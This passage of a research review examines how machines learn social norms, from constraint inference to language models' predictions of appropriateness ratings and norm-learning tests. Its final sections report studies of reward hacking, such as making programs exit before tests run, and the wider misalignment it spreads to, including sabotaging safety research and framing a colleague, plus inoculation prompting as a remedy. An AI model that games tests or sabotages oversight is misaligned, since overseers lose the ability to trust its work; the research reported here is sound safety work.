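This partly solves the problem of acts that never appear, because the absence of an attractive act now counts as evidence that it is forbidden, but it doesn't help with unattractive acts. In one simulation, the method failed to discover that a certain diagonal move was forbidden, since hardly anyone would have made it anyway. Similarly, most people don't want to stab their colleagues, so the fact that they don't is weak evidence of a rule against it. The method also needs a limited list of possible constraints, because otherwise the best explanation is always that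 everything nobody did is forbidden.

The method relies on assumptions to tell a norm from a taste. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the standard approach assumes that the rewards are known and that the demonstrations contain no violations. If people walked around a lawn because they disliked wet grass, a program given only their preference for short paths would infer a rule against crossing it. The program also wouldn't identify what kind of rule it was. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" both for a legal speed limit and for the limit of what a car's engine can do. Li and colleagues avoided this confusion in their simulated communities by ensuring that a newcomer could always break the norm and would be publicly sanctioned for doing so.

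The method can't infer the speed limit from the speeding drivers, because a single violation rules out a constraint. If most drivers exceed a limit of 50 and nobody goes above 80, the program may infer a limit of 80. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would allow for occasional violations, but that wouldn't cover a limit that nine in ten drivers break.

### Rules that stretch over time

Temporal logic can express rules about the order of events, such as "whenever Anna washes up, Ben washes up next". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes how Kasenberg and Scheutz used it to learn norms by observation. Their program weights the candidate norms so that the behaviour that best follows the weighted norms is as close as possible to what people did.

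This solves the washing-up problem, and people can read the resulting rules and correct them. Weights also allow the program to keep a norm that people sometimes violate. But the program still scores norms by how well they match behaviour, so a speed limit that nine in ten drivers ignore would probably get little weight. A rule's form also doesn't show that it is a norm. Temporal logic can express "Shoppers always pick up milk last", but that may be true only because the fridge is next to the till.

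### What people say and punish

Sanctions can help distinguish a norm from a taste when the behaviour itself can't. If both explanations predict that diners return their trays nine times in ten, seeing a thousand returned trays doesn't help us tell which is right. But the scolding that the traveller saw in the cafeteria was 15 times as likely if there was a norm as if there wasn't, so it is evidence of a norm.

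Drivers' statements about speeding help only if the program models them separately from the driving. Suppose nine of ten drivers speed, and eight of the ten say that one ought to keep to the limit. If the program treats choices and answers as equally good evidence of a single reward, 11 of the 20 observations favour speeding, and the inferred difference in reward between speeding and keeping to the limit is $\ln(11/9) \approx 0.2$. This implies that the drivers are almost indifferent, when in fact they speed readily and disapprove of it. The program needs one quantity for what drivers want and another for what they think is required, as in the models that infer a shared norm alongside personal desires.

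Statements are also the only one of these remedies that easily covers acts nobody performs or wants to perform. A person can tell a robot never to throw furniture out of the window, even if she has never seen anyone do it. But she may not think to mention it because it seems too obvious to her.

Speaking and scolding are conduct too, so learning from either still relies partly on the assumption that conduct reveals values. People may say they disapprove of speeding because saying so sounds responsible. They may also punish those who obey. On some roads, a driver who keeps to the limit gets honked at and tailgated, while drivers who speed past him get no reaction. A program that learned from these sanctions would infer that drivers must speed. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, that might be the norm on that road, although the law forbids speeding and most of the drivers agree with the law.

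## How well language models predict what people judge appropriate

The text used to train a language model contains far more talk about speeding, queueing and shoplifting than any observer could overhear. Developers first train the model to predict this text, which produces a base model. They then adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage called post-training or alignment. Because the text is full of advice, complaints and gossip, the model could learn many norms in the first stage without anyone intending to teach them. It could learn more from the raters' approval in the second.

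Some earlier systems learned moral judgements directly as labels. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, which learned from a collection of people's judgements called the Norm Bank. Its developers said their aim was mainly descriptive, so Delphi was meant to learn that people think abandoning babies is bad, rather than that doing so is bad. They also noted that people are more likely to say an act should be avoided if they believe most people avoid it, so such labels partly record what people think is common.

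### Estimating the average rating

General-purpose models now do very well at a similar task. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario. They then compared how far each model's estimates typically were from the average ratings with how far each participant's own ratings were.

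| Model | Average error, in points | People outperformed | People outperformed, with the model's answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because people could answer only in whole numbers. But it still favours the models, since they were predicting the average rating while the participants were giving their own. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates an act's appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste.

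The spread of the ratings suggests that this reply is only partly successful. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the median standard error was 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about $0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0$ points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a typical one was 1.6 points from the average. A participant who knew every average, but gave her own opinion as the survey asked, would probably have scored worse than all four models.

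A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by having 320 people and six models estimate the averages for the same scenarios. The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme estimates, as if each act were simply right or wrong.

People's mistakes differed from person to person, whereas the models tended to make the same ones. This matters for anyone who wants to combine estimates. If $n$ estimators each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

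$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

In the 2025 study, the correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.5. At that level, averaging four models removes about a fifth of the error, and averaging any number of similar models removes at most about 30%. If people's errors were independent, averaging 25 people would remove 80%. The best estimates in the follow-up came from combining people with models.

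Some of the shared errors may show how the models reach their estimates. Americans rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, but all four models in the 2025 study rated it below 2. The models rated kissing at the movies between 6.1 and 7.5, compared with people's average of 4.6. Three of the four rated reading in church much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest tentatively that people judging reading in church thought of hymns and prayers, and that mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Films and novels may also make kissing in cinemas look more welcome than it is.

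Hardly anyone can have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, so the models can't simply be repeating verdicts from their training text. They must somehow combine what the text implies about jigsaw puzzles with what it implies about elevators. This usually works, but it would fail where the situation changes what the behaviour counts as, as it does with mumbling. One would expect roughly this pattern of success and failure from Churchland's prototypes.

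### Ninety societies

Knowing a norm includes knowing where it applies, and the models are much worse at this. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios.

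Within a society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But they estimated the differences between societies at only 43–49% of their measured size. They were also poor at predicting which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates for a scenario correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. Correcting for noise raised the estimated differences a little, to 47–54% of their measured size, and the correlations across societies to 0.26–0.40.

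A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose people in one country rate laughing at a party at +2 and laughing at a funeral at −2, while people in another rate them at +1.5 and −1. A model that answered +2 and −2 for both countries would get the order right in each but would capture nothing about how the countries differ. Most of the variation in ratings within a country comes from the difference between parties and funerals, which is much the same everywhere.

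The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the local average than 46% of respondents did by giving their own opinions, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. In each model's worst society, the figure was between 2% and 17%. Some of the models' error came from exaggerating the differences between scenarios and rating behaviour as slightly less acceptable overall than people did, rather than from ignorance of the local culture.

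The models predicted judgements about some behaviours better than others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that people in the survey tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in such behaviours. A guidebook, for example, is more likely to warn tourists about kissing in public than to explain where locals read newspapers. This explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours, but it is consistent with models learning norms from people's descriptions of them.

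Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These answers were not especially close to what Americans had said, so the models seem to default to an only partly accurate picture of American norms.

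The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey with one from about twenty years earlier in 26 of the same societies, and had the models estimate the ratings at both times. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini was right for 65%, and the other three for 46–52%.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, but this probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5's error. The students' averages were almost identical to everyone's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The variation doesn't seem to be random either. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours from the kinds of moral concern each one raises and how much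 different societies care about them. Everyday behaviour may be less predictable, but a better learner could probably still predict its norms more accurately than GPT-5 did. It isn't clear that newer models will do so without help. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, although the comparison is uneven because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

### What post-training changes

Strimling and colleagues credit the models' accuracy to statistical learning from language alone. But all four models had gone through post-training, and the study included no base models for comparison. Some of that accuracy may have come from people's ratings of the models' answers.

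Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models before and after alignment, though they studied choices in games rather than ratings of behaviour. They took 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its aligned version. For each decision a person made, such as whether to accept an offer, they measured the probability each model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They judged the better model in each pair to be the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. In the games with several rounds, people played against language models, though they didn't know this for certain. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs that gave no usable prediction, so the totals vary.

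| What people were deciding | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to trust a seller, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-player games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-player games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models when people had earlier rounds to respond to, but worse when each choice stood alone. This also happened within the bargaining games, where aligned models did better than base models in the first round and much worse from the second onwards. So alignment had not made the models worse at every prediction. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not bring the aligned ones level with the base models.

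Shapira and colleagues attribute the result to a "normative bias" that models get from alignment. They use "normative" in two senses. One is behaviour that people approve of, such as being fair and cooperative. The other is what a theory of rational choice recommends, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. Neither sense refers to a standard that a community enforces, and the two can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater would be unlikely to call cooperative.

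The first sense fits the repeated games well, since people bluff and retaliate in ways that raters might not endorse. In theory, a common form of alignment turns a base model's probabilities $\pi_0(x)$ into

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is how highly raters score an answer and $\beta$ limits how far the model can move from where it started. Suppose 40% of people reject a stingy offer in order to punish whoever made it, and the base model has learned this. If raters prefer accepting by $2\beta$, the odds of accepting rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the aligned model expects only 8% to reject. It would be making the opposite mistake to a program that watches speeding drivers and concludes that people approve of speeding.

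Approval explains the results for single games less well. In those games, aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions, and raters have no obvious reason to reward that. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that such games are common in textbooks and that alignment may reinforce the textbook answers. Reinforcing those answers would be different from learning what people approve of.

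None of this shows whether post-training makes models better or worse at predicting norms. It might well make them better, because a rating of appropriateness resembles approval more than a move in a bargaining game does. Researchers could test this by giving the 555 scenarios to base models and their aligned versions.

### Answers that lean towards an ideal

Models can also mix up what is common and what is good when nobody asks them for a judgement. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, and then for a single spontaneous answer. The spontaneous answers tended to shift from the average towards the ideal. Bear and Knobe found a similar shift in people's idea of a normal amount. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the work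 on models, reports the shift for 500 concepts and 15 models, and finds that it is stronger in larger models and after post-training.

Some of the early evidence for this was weak. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the work, reported that GPT-4's single answers fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 quantities. But many of these answers were small numbers that made little sense. GPT-4 put the average number of calories in a day at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, yet its single answers averaged 3.7. Since the ideal was usually lower than the average, a program that answered "3" to every question would have fallen on the ideal side for 26 quantities.

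Their experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" is more convincing. GPT-4 read how many hours a week 100 people spent glubbing, with a grade for each. In one version more glubbing was healthy and earned better grades, and in another it was the reverse. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both versions, but when it had to name one number, its answer shifted from the average towards the hours with better grades. Because the shift changed direction with the grades, a bias towards small numbers can't explain it.

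Post-training may also distort single answers in ways unrelated to ideals. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models choosing among equally likely options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, and traced this to post-training. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, training on preferences also makes a model's answers less varied, and none of the tested models gave answers as varied as people's. Someone who wants to know how a community behaves should therefore ask a model to describe the whole range of behaviour rather than to play one member after another.

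*A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that these ideals often clash with human judgements. In a medical example, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to give patients shorter recovery times than its own estimate of the average. This kind of drift mixes a description of what happens with a view of what ought to happen that possibly nobody in the community shares.

### Predicting a verdict and working one out

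The American results are good evidence that people could learn norms the same way they learn concepts. The models had no bodies, no firsthand social experience and, as far as anyone knows, no built-in system for norms, but they predicted the average judgment better than most people could. So language contains the information, and a general learning method can extract it. The results are weaker evidence about children, who hear only a tiny fraction of the language the models were trained on and begin to enforce rules by the age of three.

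The text also contains the judgments of people who already had norms. Similarly, a person can learn from cookbooks which mushrooms are poisonous, but only because other people ate them and got ill. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes a related argument that training records the statistics of language that norms have already shaped, and is "not an acquisition of normativity". It adds that people adopt some of what models write, which can change the language that later models learn from. If models keep describing societies as more alike than they are, and people believe them, the descriptions could become slightly more accurate.

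Leibo and colleagues could reply that people are in the same position, since Alice didn't invent the prohibition on eating apples either. This limited point seems right. Children get most of their norms from others too, so the models' reliance on human verdicts doesn't show that they learned in an inferior way.

The difference matters more when a model's training text contains no verdict on the case. The people who judged John's fishing hook had to work out what would happen to the lake if everyone used it. The survey scenarios rarely require such reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before estimating each rating in the 90 societies, while GPT-5.4 did not, yet all three matched the ratings within a society about equally well. A better test would vary one fact that changes the answer, such as how many people want to use the hook, and check whether a model's estimates change at the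 same point as people's judgements. A model might pass, and its success would then be harder to explain by verdicts in its training text.

Predicting the average verdict is sometimes enough. Legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would think, so *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used language models to replicate three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. If a legal standard depends on ordinary people's judgements, an accurate prediction of those judgements is evidence of what the standard requires.

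An average rating still leaves out much of what a norm learner needs to know. A score of 4.5 could mean that everybody finds an act slightly awkward, or that half the population thinks it fine and the other half outrageous. Such splits are quite likely, since Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that people's judgements vary too much within a country for a single national label to capture them. A low score also doesn't mean that an act is forbidden. In the global survey, one possible objection to each behaviour was that it "lacks sense", and people can find an act senseless without thinking that anyone must avoid it.

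A model could probably predict how appropriate Americans find it to wear shoes at work, but the newcomer at the office wants to know the rules of one office, and perhaps nobody has ever written about them. She, or a model in her place, would have to learn them from how her colleagues react.

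## Can language models learn a rule from how a community enforces it?

A model would need normative competence to learn an office's rules from how colleagues react. This is the ability to find out which norms a community enforces, and to follow them, without being told what they are. Familiar situations can't test this, because a model may already know the answer from its training text. So Gillian Hadfield, who worked on the study of violation labels, has helped build two tests with invented norms that a model could not have read about.

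### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a newcomer model into a debate with two member models that already shared a norm. All three answered the same difficult multiple-choice question and then revised their answers over three rounds of discussion. The norm might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, to begin with the invented word "gramblix", or to write "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, the members shared their reasoning with it, which helped it answer correctly. If not, they sent only "No response." Each norm lasted for 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly watched the members talk to each other, but it took part more often over time.

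There were 48 norms, and a refusal ruled out only those that the newcomer's message happened to satisfy. The members' own messages were more informative. Suppose a message satisfies any given norm by accident one time in ten. After two messages from members, only $47 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.5$ wrong norms would still fit on average, so a learner who had the list could identify the norm very quickly. The newcomer had no list, so much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right candidates, as we would expect if the moderate claim is true.

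Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when they used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than the usual newcomer. Its answers were right less than 30% of the time. They conclude that a model needs a separate component for norms, which they call a normative module. But this newcomer also had less information. In its instructions, the researchers encouraged it to re-establish dialogue if the others wouldn't engage, and never mentioned that there might be a rule.

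They then tried four modules, each of which rewrote the newcomer's draft before the members saw it:

- *Direct Edit* read conversations between members and changed the draft to match their way of communicating.
- *Infer + Edit* first described the norm in a sentence or two, then edited the draft to fit.
- *Contrastive* compared the members' messages with newcomer messages that had met with a refusal.
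- *Theory of Mind* kept notes on what it thought the norm was, what it was unsure of, and what each member seemed to believe.

The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B and the members were GPT-5 nano, both small models. The newcomer followed the norm 69% of the time on average when the modules ran on Gemma 4 31B, 36% when they ran on Qwen3 8B, and 35% when they ran on GPT-5 nano.

Direct Edit did best, at 61%, although it did not require models to work out a rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 but 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3, perhaps because a wrong description made every later edit wrong. Churchland would presumably have welcomed this result, since the weaker models did better by matching examples than by stating a rule first.

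Some kinds of norm were much easier than others:

| What the norm required | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| A small addition, such as a symbol or fixed phrase | 61% |
| An invented word in a fixed place | about 45% |
| A word used at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Control of the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| An invented word in place of an ordinary one | 30% |
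| A word used exactly a certain number of times | 17% |

These rates are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for including a check mark is 55% instead of 79%. The rates also combine the ability to infer a rule with the ability to follow it, because a model may know that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Some differences between rates are hard to explain by the ability to infer norms. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed a rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. With the Contrastive module, it included a star symbol 79% of the time but never included a star emoji. The module's editing instructions banned special characters, which conflicts with both norms and might account for some of its failures.

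### Quirks that nobody enforced

A model could do well in this debate by copying everything the members did. To test for this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks unrelated to the norm, such as writing entirely in lowercase or using exclamation marks everywhere. Nobody refused to talk to a newcomer who left these out.

The models copied the quirks too. Those that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. The two modules that attended to refusals, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the quirks somewhat less.

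Copying a harmless quirk can still be sensible, however, just as a new employee might sensibly take her shoes off in case there is a rule. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the members require the invented word "velmish". Wrongly leaving it out would lose the newcomer a round of help, and including it takes only one extra word. The newcomer should therefore include it if a round of help is worth more than ten extra words.

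The rules the modules wrote down are therefore better evidence than what they copied. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module concluded that it was to include "velmish". Both modules were wrong about the norm, not just cautious. The evidence to avoid these mistakes was available, since a member who never wrote "velmish" still got answers. But the messages given to the Theory of Mind module didn't have labels showing who wrote them, which made it harder to recognise a personal habit.

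Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying them left less room for the answer. The newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A sonnet might use up half of it, so a newcomer that understood the norm should have skipped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Instead, both its accuracy and its rate of following the norm fell sharply with almost every module and model. With Gemma 4, both fell by more than half.

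Wynn and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the models kept copying. They contrast this with children, who copy pointless steps because they infer a norm, but copy fewer when doing so has a greater downside. They see over-imitation as evidence of some normative competence in children but of a lack of it in the models.

The comparison with children is loose. No child took part in the debate, and a child who watches someone open a puzzle box can often see which steps do nothing, whereas nothing about the word "velmish" shows whether it matters. Some evidence also suggests that children over-imitate partly out of habit. Another possible explanation for the fall in the models' performance is that they had more trouble finding the norm, because a lightning bolt is harder to notice among sonnets and checklists.

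The experiment separates what members of a community do from what they enforce, which usually go together, and the models mostly learned what members do. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are good at mimicking behaviour but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from small models and from norms about the format of a text. In Direct Edit, the norms also competed with a request to match how members communicate, so a module that copied members' quirks was following its instructions.

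### Stronger models in a simulated café

Stronger models have since been tested differently, in simulated communities that Li and colleagues built, where a red X appears on anyone who breaks the norm. A model spends 200 steps in a café with a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. It then has to complete new tasks there and in another building without breaking the rule. The tasks are designed so that the shortest route always breaks it.

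| Newcomer | Finished the task without a violation, same café | Same rule, another building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| Four smaller models | 0–3% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 91% | 89% |

The strongest models have some normative competence, but they score well below the 88% that people reached at their best. GPT-5.6 Sol failed mostly because it didn't find the rule, since it nearly always succeeded once it knew the rule. It could also apply a rule in a building it had never seen, which would be difficult if it had only memorised others' routes.

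Li and colleagues also tested for mimicry more directly. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave everyone else in the community an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after each step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never treated the habit as the norm. On one of the other two, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

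This is some evidence against the view that models can only mimic, because the model disregarded something that everybody did. The evidence is limited to one model and to norms that the model had already mastered. The success rate also doesn't show whether the model copied the pauses, since pausing broke no rule. The strongest models still inferred too many norms. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% were ones that nobody enforced and another 29% repeated its instructions. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner also inferred too many norms, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models.

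The models' descriptions of the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after someone else had, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol described the norm as forbidding anyone to move near a member of another group. It kept this description while others made 173 such moves without a sanction, and gave it up only after it was sanctioned itself.

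Most people in the same test, by contrast, said they had learned at least partly by watching others. But the models were at a disadvantage, because the prompt described their own sanctions in words and showed other agents' sanctions only as marks in the picture. The models' memory also covered just the last ten steps, plus a few earlier steps with sanctions, so most of the 173 moves were no longer in it by the end. A fairer test would describe everyone's sanctions in the same way and let the model keep a longer record.

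One of Li and colleagues' training experiments bears directly on whether norm learning is classification. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm, using the correct answers as feedback. Its accuracy on norms it had not seen in training rose from 53% to 80%. But when placed in a community with such a norm, the model never finished its task without a violation, either before or after the training.

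This supports the view that a learner can classify violations without having learned to follow norms, but less strongly than it first appears, because the model was also bad at getting around the café. It completed only 24% of its goals both before and after the training, so it might have failed even with a perfect grasp of the rule. Training it on both judging violations and choosing moves raised its success to 14%, compared with 2% for choosing moves alone. Judging violations therefore seems to help a learner that can also act on the judgement.

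Simple reinforcement learners learned even less from punishment alone. Li and colleagues trained them for a million steps on each norm. The penalty for each violation was twice the reward for reaching a goal, and collisions carried a smaller penalty. The learners found that they could avoid punishment by waiting, but they didn't learn what the punishment was for. They chose to wait more than half the time, and in about a fifth of the test runs they did nothing else.

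The debate and café tests measure only part of what Hadfield means by normative competence. On her account, a competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts both its own behaviour and what it sanctions in others. The newcomers in these tests only had to comply. Nobody has yet asked these models to sanction others, as a three-year-old does by protesting when a puppet tips the board.

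### The same behaviour, with and without permission

Training can also test whether a model distinguishes permitted acts from forbidden ones. A programmer can reward the same behaviour twice, once with a prompt that permits it and once without. If the model makes the distinction, it should learn something different in each case.

The behaviour researchers have studied most is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was for. For instance, a model might make a program exit before any tests run so that none can fail. In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to reward hack in training also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from narrow to much wider bad behaviour emergent misalignment. When a prompt during training presented reward hacking as acceptable,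 the models still hacked, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the reduction as 75–90%.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced its effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They rewarded it for passing 103 sets of coding tests altered to be wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other settings, such as one where they could frame a colleague. But those that learned to cheat under a prompt describing reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never cheated.

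Other attempts have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. A prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misalignment on average. One of the three agreed that the results were hard to interpret, because misalignment was low on most of their tests and the error bars were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that misalignment in that study varied between models and runs, so inoculation had less to prevent.

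A simple calculation shows how permission could matter. Suppose that 5% of the characters a model might play are malicious, and that these cheat 90% of the time. Decent characters cheat 5% of the time when cheating is not allowed, and 80% of the time when it is. Then

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{cheats, not allowed}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.49,$$

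while the same calculation for permitted cheating gives 0.06. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it may have a similar effect. A model that learns to cheat without permission also learns to be the kind of character who cheats, and that character does other bad things. With permission, the cheating reveals little about the character. An observer reasons similarly about a colleague in outdoor shoes, who may be inconsiderate, unless the manager has just told everyone to keep their shoes on.

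### Permission or expectation?

The calculation doesn't depend on permission, since it would work equally well for anything that made cheating more likely. The experiments that introduced the technique suggest that it may not depend on permission in models either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Permission can't explain this result, because nobody had forbidden Spanish.

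They also trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws, which normally leads to emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented it, even though the prompt hardly gives the model permission to behave badly. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a prompt makes the training examples less surprising, so the model can fit them without changing how it behaves in general. In a second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better, as this explanation predicts, though Anthropic describes the correlation as noisy.

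The models respond to what the prompt means. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a very similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not. But the models could respond to meaning without grasping permission. A prompt that permits cheating may work because it leads the model to expect cheating, just as "You may park here" leads people to expect parked cars.

If models did represent permission, they should also represent its limits. A newcomer who hears that shoes are fine today because the floor is being replaced shouldn't conclude that she may also take her colleagues' lunches. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt describing a model that does this and "handles every other input truthfully and helpfully". When they later used the same prompt with other questions,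 about 12% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt limited the bad behaviour to trivia. The figure was about 22% when the wrong answers in training had come from another model.

Prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also bring bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues used training examples that normally lead a model to take on the persona of Hitler when a question asks for a certain answer format. They inoculated models against this with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models then rarely or never gave Hitler's name in reply to such questions, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. When the inoculation prompt was restored, they gave it nearly every time. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, even though a model that treated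 the original prompt as permission should have treated this one as a prohibition.

The results vary with the method. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong trivia answers, neither harmless nor opposite versions of the prompt led to misaligned answers. Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own answers, so Anthropic's models may be less prone to this problem than the Hitler experiment suggests. Inoculation still seems to tie behaviour partly to a prompt's wording. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can do this to good traits as well as bad ones.

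Jose and Stastny tried to give a model a lasting belief that reward hacking was acceptable, instead of stating this in every prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model endorsed reward hacking, argued for it in debates and approved more of its own hacks, so by the usual tests it had learned that hacking was permitted. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents.

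A model can evidently say that an act is allowed and still learn from it as if it were wrong. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents were too few to undo the link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from far more text. The documents may even have strengthened that link by mentioning the two together so often. When they used documents to link reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning that the model did not already associate with it, learning to hack did lead the model to reason that way. These results come from one model and one kind of task, and a larger or better set of documents might work.

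An experiment could separate the effects of permission and expectation by using two prompts that make cheating equally predictable. One would describe a model that cheats on tests because its developers allow it, and the other would describe a model that cheats even though they have forbidden it. If only the first prevented wider misalignment, that would suggest permission contributes to the effect, whereas if both did, expectation would be enough. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, which worked, is already close to the second version.
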